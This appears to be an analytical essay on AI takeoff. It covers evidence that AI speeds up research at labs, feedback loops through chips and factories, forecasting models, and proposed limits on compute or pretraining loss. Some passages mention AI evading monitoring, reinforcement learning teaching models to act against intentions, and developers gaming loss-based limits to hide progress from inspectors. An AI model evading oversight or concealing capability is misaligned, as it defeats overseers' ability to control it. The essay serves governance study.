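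Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this argument. It tested how well several curves predicted later results on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall, and reasoning models progressed two to three times as fast. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. METR's estimate for Anthropic also covers well-specified tasks, the kind on which reinforcement learning should help most.

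METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But after seeing Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, it still guessed that AI now accounts for most of the faster pace. That guess is some evidence, although Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

Neither explanation covers both companies. Reinforcement learning comes after the stage that OpenAI's loss measures, and OpenAI's delay in scaling had no direct effect on Anthropic. AI assistance could explain both accelerations, which counts in its favour, but so could the large increase in chips at both companies. Two separate catch-ups within a few months would also not be a great coincidence in such a fast-moving industry.

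### Discoveries outside AI companies

If AI can greatly speed up research, public discoveries should be coming faster. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected public records up to August and looked for changes in pace around January 2026.

The clearest change was in computer security. People reported 39 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by early August 2026, compared with 6 in all of 2025. AI demonstrably found 18 of the 39. For the data-transfer program cURL, the number rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. Most of cURL's 2026 vulnerabilities were minor, though, and across all software the number that attackers exploit has grown far less than the number reported.

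Mathematics had probably sped up too, but this was harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers posted each month roughly doubled between January and July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists.

Progress on algorithms is the closest public equivalent to progress in AI research. Cunningham and Rush examined seven series that track it, including the NanoGPT speedrun, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 on fixed hardware. Its developers have credited a language model with one change, which made the program 0.6 per cent faster.

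One of the seven series has since departed sharply from its earlier trend. It tracks the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices. Between 2010 and 2024, six improvements lowered the record by only 0.0024, to about 2.37. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method found by AI that lowers the exponent to 9/4, and outside researchers have since proved the result again. Andreas Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that in November OpenAI added an AI-generated proof that the exponent can go no lower and formalized the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The August findings are therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

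They were also incomplete, because AI companies have good reason to keep efficiency gains secret. Anthropic has limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 will help with building frontier AI, so outsiders may benefit less than its own staff. Cunningham and Rush suggest that spending also matters. People have paid for a huge amount of AI work on finding vulnerabilities and possibly much less on chess programs. Slow progress in public algorithms is consistent with fast progress inside the companies, but does not independently confirm it.

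### Data that could separate the explanations

The proposed causes predict different things, and several may be at work together.

| Cause | What company data would show | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | Loss stays on the old curve when plotted against compute | Progress follows the size of training runs |
| Stored research | Many of the new methods date from 2024 and 2025 | Progress slows when the backlog runs out |
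| Reinforcement learning at large scale | Benchmark scores rise much more than loss improves | Progress stays at the new pace |
| More experiment compute | Research speeds up most in teams that got more chips | Progress follows the supply of chips |
| AI doing research | Teams with better AI find improvements faster on the same chips | Progress speeds up as models improve |

Raschka has asked for the simplest of these data, a plot of OpenAI's loss against training compute. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, larger training runs explain the fall in loss. If they lie below it, better software explains the fall, but the plot would not show whether people or AI improved the software. To show that, OpenAI would have to say when its researchers found each important method and how much AI helped. The dates alone would be a strong but incomplete test of gw's account.

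The most useful numbers Anthropic could publish would be its quarterly compute for experiments and for reinforcement learning. The experiment figures would show whether Tadepalli's correction is about right, and the reinforcement learning figures would test nostalgebraist's explanation, which predicts a large increase in reinforcement learning in late 2025. METR has seen Anthropic's training compute for each stage, so Anthropic could settle part of this by lifting some redactions.

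An experiment would be better still. Anthropic could randomly assign some research teams to work with a year-old model for a month or two, keep their compute the same, and compare their progress with the other teams'. This would directly measure what AI adds, without relying on staff surveys, lines of code or a chain of assumptions linking a benchmark to researchers' productivity. No company has published such a test, possibly because it would slow some of the company's work.

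## Takeoff when the loop runs through chips and factories

Even if software alone can't sustain the acceleration, AI could increase the supply of computing power. It could design better chips, and robots could build more factories to make them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats these as two more feedback loops. Both are slower than the software loop and depend on many more companies and countries.

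### Better chips and more factories

The chip-technology loop starts once AI can do all the intellectual work of researchers at companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them). Better chips provide more computing power from the same number of factories, so developers can train better AI and run more copies of it. Those copies then design the next chips.

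Davidson and colleagues expect AI companies to automate their own research first, because they can observe their staff and generate the training data themselves. Chip researchers work elsewhere, do a wider range of tasks and often pass on their skills in person. They also have to test ideas in the physical world, so AI would get slower feedback on its work.

Factories can begin making a new chip design within weeks, but the new chips take much longer to outnumber the old ones. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months. If the number of chips has grown at the same rate, factories need about a year to make as many as already exist. New manufacturing methods take months longer because factories have to install them first.

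The chip-production loop also needs capable robots, because AI and robots would have to mine and transport the materials, build the factories and run them. A chip factory takes years to build, so this loop has the longest delay. The growth factors and probabilities in the table are Davidson and colleagues' very rough estimates.

| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
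| Work AI has to automate | Research at AI companies | Research at chip companies and their suppliers | Mining, construction and factory work |
| Main delay | About three months to train a model | Many months to make new chips | Years to build factories |
| Room for growth in effective compute | 10¹² times | 10⁶ times | 10⁵ times |
| Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Who could control it | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the US | Also chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Also mining, energy and construction firms, including those in China and the Gulf states |
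| Who could observe it | Mainly the company's own staff | Chip companies and their customers | Anyone with satellite images or trade data |

The limits are a long way off. Only about two of the six orders of magnitude for chip technology are available with the current kind of chip. The rest would require computers that approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computing can use. The five orders of magnitude for chip production assume that factories and data centres use only energy captured on Earth, and capturing all of the sun's output would add another nine. Six orders of magnitude in compute per dollar will take about 40 years if it keeps doubling every two years, and five orders of magnitude more chips will take about 17 years if the stock doubles every year. These loops matter for takeoff only if AI makes growth much faster than these rates.

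Davidson and colleagues think chip production is the most likely of the three to accelerate, because the argument for it is simple. If robots can build everything in the supply chain, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much in the same time. That gives steady exponential growth, and any improvement in the robots makes the next doubling faster. Scarce raw materials could slow the loop, but innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

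For chip technology, the evidence is the high return to past hardware research. Compute per dollar doubled about five times for each doubling of all research inputs. But AI researchers would supply only the thinking, not the laboratories and equipment, so the return to their work would be lower.

The loops also strengthen each other. In the basic model of the software loop, software efficiency rises as R^r, where R is cumulative research effort. If chip performance rises as R^h, the two together rise as

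R^r × R^h = R^(r + h).

Acceleration then requires only that r + h is above 1. With r and h both at 0.6, neither loop would accelerate alone, but together they would. This leaves out the delays and assumes that both kinds of research grow in proportion. Davidson and colleagues estimate the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent when robots also build the factories. These figures don't account for regulation or conflict.

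In the gradual scenario, progress begins at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up as industry expands, until effective compute doubles every few months or faster. In a bumpier scenario, software efficiency quickly rises about a thousandfold, roughly the gap in effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then progress slows until better chips and more factories arrive. In the fastest scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips and factories much sooner.

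That last step is the hardest to judge. As evidence that the delays could shrink, Davidson and colleagues point out that a population of fruit flies, and so the number of fly brains, can roughly double in a day. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and the comparison is little help in estimating how soon anyone could replace a factory that takes years to build.

### Two models that combine compute and software

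Davidson's 2023 report was an early attempt to put hardware, software and automation into one model. It builds on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain and gave a median date of 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. Davidson added the effect of AI on research. In outline, the model repeats four steps:

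1. Spending, chips and software determine the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do.
3. AI does that share of the research on software and chips, alongside people.
4. The research improves software and chips, with diminishing returns, which raises effective compute again.

Davidson's best guess was that AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all cognitive tasks as to do 20 per cent of them. His model's central estimate was that this transition would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

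The size of that gap strongly affects the result. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take four years even if AI didn't speed up research. A hundredfold gap would take two years and a millionfold gap would take six. Nobody has a good way to measure the gap in advance, because it depends on how much harder the last tasks are than the first.

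With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and updated inputs move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. GATE, an Epoch AI model that uses a similar method, predicts 2034 with its median settings.

The AI Futures model replaces the comparison with the brain with a benchmark trend. METR measures the length of programming task that an AI can complete, counted in the time the task takes a person. The model extrapolates how this length grows with effective compute, and its makers guess how long the tasks must be before AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. Research then depends on

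progress = number of experiments × value of each experiment.

Automated coding increases the number of experiments, but only until compute runs short. "Research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, makes each experiment more valuable. The model covers the progression from full automation of coding to research taste that matches the best human's, and then to superintelligence. Throughout, ideas become harder to find and the company's supply of compute keeps growing.

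Takeoff in this model depends mainly on how fast research taste improves. To isolate its effect, the AI Futures Project holds compute fixed, lets only taste improve, and calculates how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes compared with the one before. With median settings, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long. In *AI 2027*, the figure was about 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 45 months at 1.2 and 17 months at 0.7. The uncertainty is large, since doublings get faster in 38 per cent of the simulations, and 17 per cent are at least as fast as *AI 2027*.

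Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers, ran it with his own settings and got a 26 per cent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43 per cent within three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The larger increase at three years makes sense, since those feedback loops need time to start.

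The model also links early AGI with fast takeoff. Among simulations in which AI becomes a superhuman programmer in 2027, 35 per cent have doublings that shorten faster than in *AI 2027*, about twice the share for all simulations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also helped build the model, wasn't sure this was right. He suspected that a late takeoff would be extremely fast because so many chips would have accumulated by then. Sandberg made the same argument in 2010. It depends on how well large stocks of chips can make up for a long wait for better methods.

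Events have cast doubt on the dates. In December 2025, Lifland's median for fully automated coding was mid-2032, and Kokotajlo thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow down within a year or two. Anthropic's capability scores have since risen about twice as fast as before. The model had also predicted superhuman programmers five years later than *AI 2027* did, and two of those years came from expecting AI to help less before then. METR's findings at Anthropic make that expectation look too pessimistic, though it remains uncertain how much of the acceleration AI caused.

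### Automating the economy or automating AI research

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI before co-founding the start-up Mechanize, expect most of the acceleration to come from the slower loops. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines how AI could make the whole economy grow many times faster. Today a country can double its machines much more quickly than its workforce, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. If AI and robots can do the work, investment increases the workforce too. Doubling both then doubles output, and a larger economy can also fund more research, which makes growth faster still.

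They doubt that AI companies could get most of these gains earlier by automating their own research, partly because of Erdil's argument about scarce compute for experiments. Another reason is that a researcher's job takes many different skills, so an AI that could do all of it could probably do much other work too. Companies would then earn far more from selling that AI across the economy than from using it only for research, and the income would pay for more chips. In a 2025 podcast interview, the two compared the term "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, because engines mattered but so did everything people built around them.

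On this view, people would see early signs of takeoff in employment, energy use and economic output. Governments would have years to respond, although growth could eventually become extremely fast.

Ryan Greenblatt considers it quite plausible that a software takeoff would come before one driven by chips and factories. AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own research early, and software changes can spread through a data centre as soon as they are ready. If research on existing chips takes AI well past human ability, AI could be decisive in hacking, weapons research or political strategy before the economy has grown much. It could also help engineers build robots and factories faster, so industry might change rapidly after the software takeoff.

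Both sides could be right about the order in which AI automates different kinds of work and still disagree about takeoff. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, while people still do nearly all the work of building chip factories, as Greenblatt's account would suggest. But Anthropic's recent acceleration coincided with more compute for experiments, which fits Erdil and Besiroglu's view that the inputs have to grow together. The two sides disagree about how far software can improve on a fixed supply of chips and how much ability AI needs before its effects no longer depend on industry. In Davidson and colleagues' bumpy scenario, progress slows after a thousandfold gain, which might be enough for hacking but far too little to run a supply chain.

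### Why limits on compute lose their grip

Governments that want to slow AI can track chips more easily than software advances, but they would have to keep lowering a cap on training compute as software improves. If software advances tripled the efficiency of training each year, governments would have to lower the cap by two thirds every year to compensate. If they left it unchanged, after four years a developer at the cap could train a model that would originally have taken 81 times as much compute.

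A compute cap probably works better than this suggests, because it also slows software progress. Some software advances help only in larger training runs, and comparisons between small models on a fixed budget suggest gains of 1.6 to 1.9 times a year. Over four years, that is a factor of about 7 to 13 instead of 81. A limit on a company's total compute would slow software progress further by leaving less compute for experiments, whereas a limit on single training runs would free chips for experiments.

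A cap also has to be low enough to affect the best models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less. A cap at the level of Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, would not have stopped any of these models.

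Stopping large training runs altogether creates a different difficulty, because chips and methods can go on improving in the meantime. If chips multiply a developer's computing power by c each year, software multiplies efficiency by s, and the pause lasts t years, the developer can afterwards use

(c × s)^t

times as much effective compute as before. With chips growing 2.5-fold a year and software threefold, a two-year pause would build up an overhang of 56 times. If the pause slowed software to 1.6 to 1.9 times a year, the overhang would be 16 to 23 times. It would be smaller again if companies with nothing new to train bought fewer chips.

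A pause is still useful even if it creates an overhang. If the pause doesn't speed up chip and software growth, the jump when it ends can at most bring AI to the level it would have reached without the pause. A two-year pause would therefore give people two more years to prepare, though up to two years of progress could then arrive at once. Governments could reduce the risk of a sudden jump by slowing chip production during the pause, or by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps afterwards.

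### Limits based on pretraining loss

A limit on pretraining loss needs no yearly correction, because better software and more compute both lower the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR researcher who thinks loss is a much better basis for a limit than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to pass each limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by finding a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's chain of thought. They would then set the next limit. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities, without knowing what they will be, at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model typically gives the correct token a probability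 of about 50 per cent.

That level may be close. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76. Going from there to 0.70 takes less than five months at the pace of improvement since February 2026, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed three weaknesses of using loss as the basis for a limit (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026).

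First, loss doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Developers could also raise the measured loss without making the model less useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. If one token in 500 contains a Z, training the model to give each of these tokens a probability of one in 10²² would raise the average loss by about 0.1, enough to hide nearly eight months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace.

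Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching AI to act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that companies could use the time to find better training methods. A limit on loss could therefore create its own overhang.

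Comparing companies is a more technical problem. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their average loss per token. Suppose two equally good models give the same total probability to a text, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. If the first has a loss of 0.91 per token, the second has a loss of 0.70. The first would appear to be at GPT-4's level and the second at Pachocki's threshold. Developers can correct for this by measuring loss per character, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy.

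Cheating is harder to prevent. An inspector could test models on secret text and look for strange gaps, such as a missing letter, but would need access to each company's unfinished models. Chips are much easier for outsiders to count. A limit on loss would therefore require either a lot of trust between rivals or much more intrusive inspection than a limit on chips.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think a simple ban of a few months on training models with lower loss would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing AI. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, is more critical of any limit on model capability, because companies would keep discovering better algorithms while they waited. If China stole those algorithms, the other side would probably end its pause abruptly. Stein-Perlman would rather limit the compute available for AI research or, as a second choice,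 delay the deployment of new models.

Alongside loss, Kaplan suggests tracking a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The research speedup reflects the software loop most directly but is also the hardest to measure, as the disagreements over Anthropic's own figures show.

He also thinks these measures could work with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. With that wait, at most four to six such models could follow one another in a year, however fast AI did the research. Companies could still make each model a bigger improvement on the last, so the wait would limit how often AI improves itself more reliably than how much it improves.
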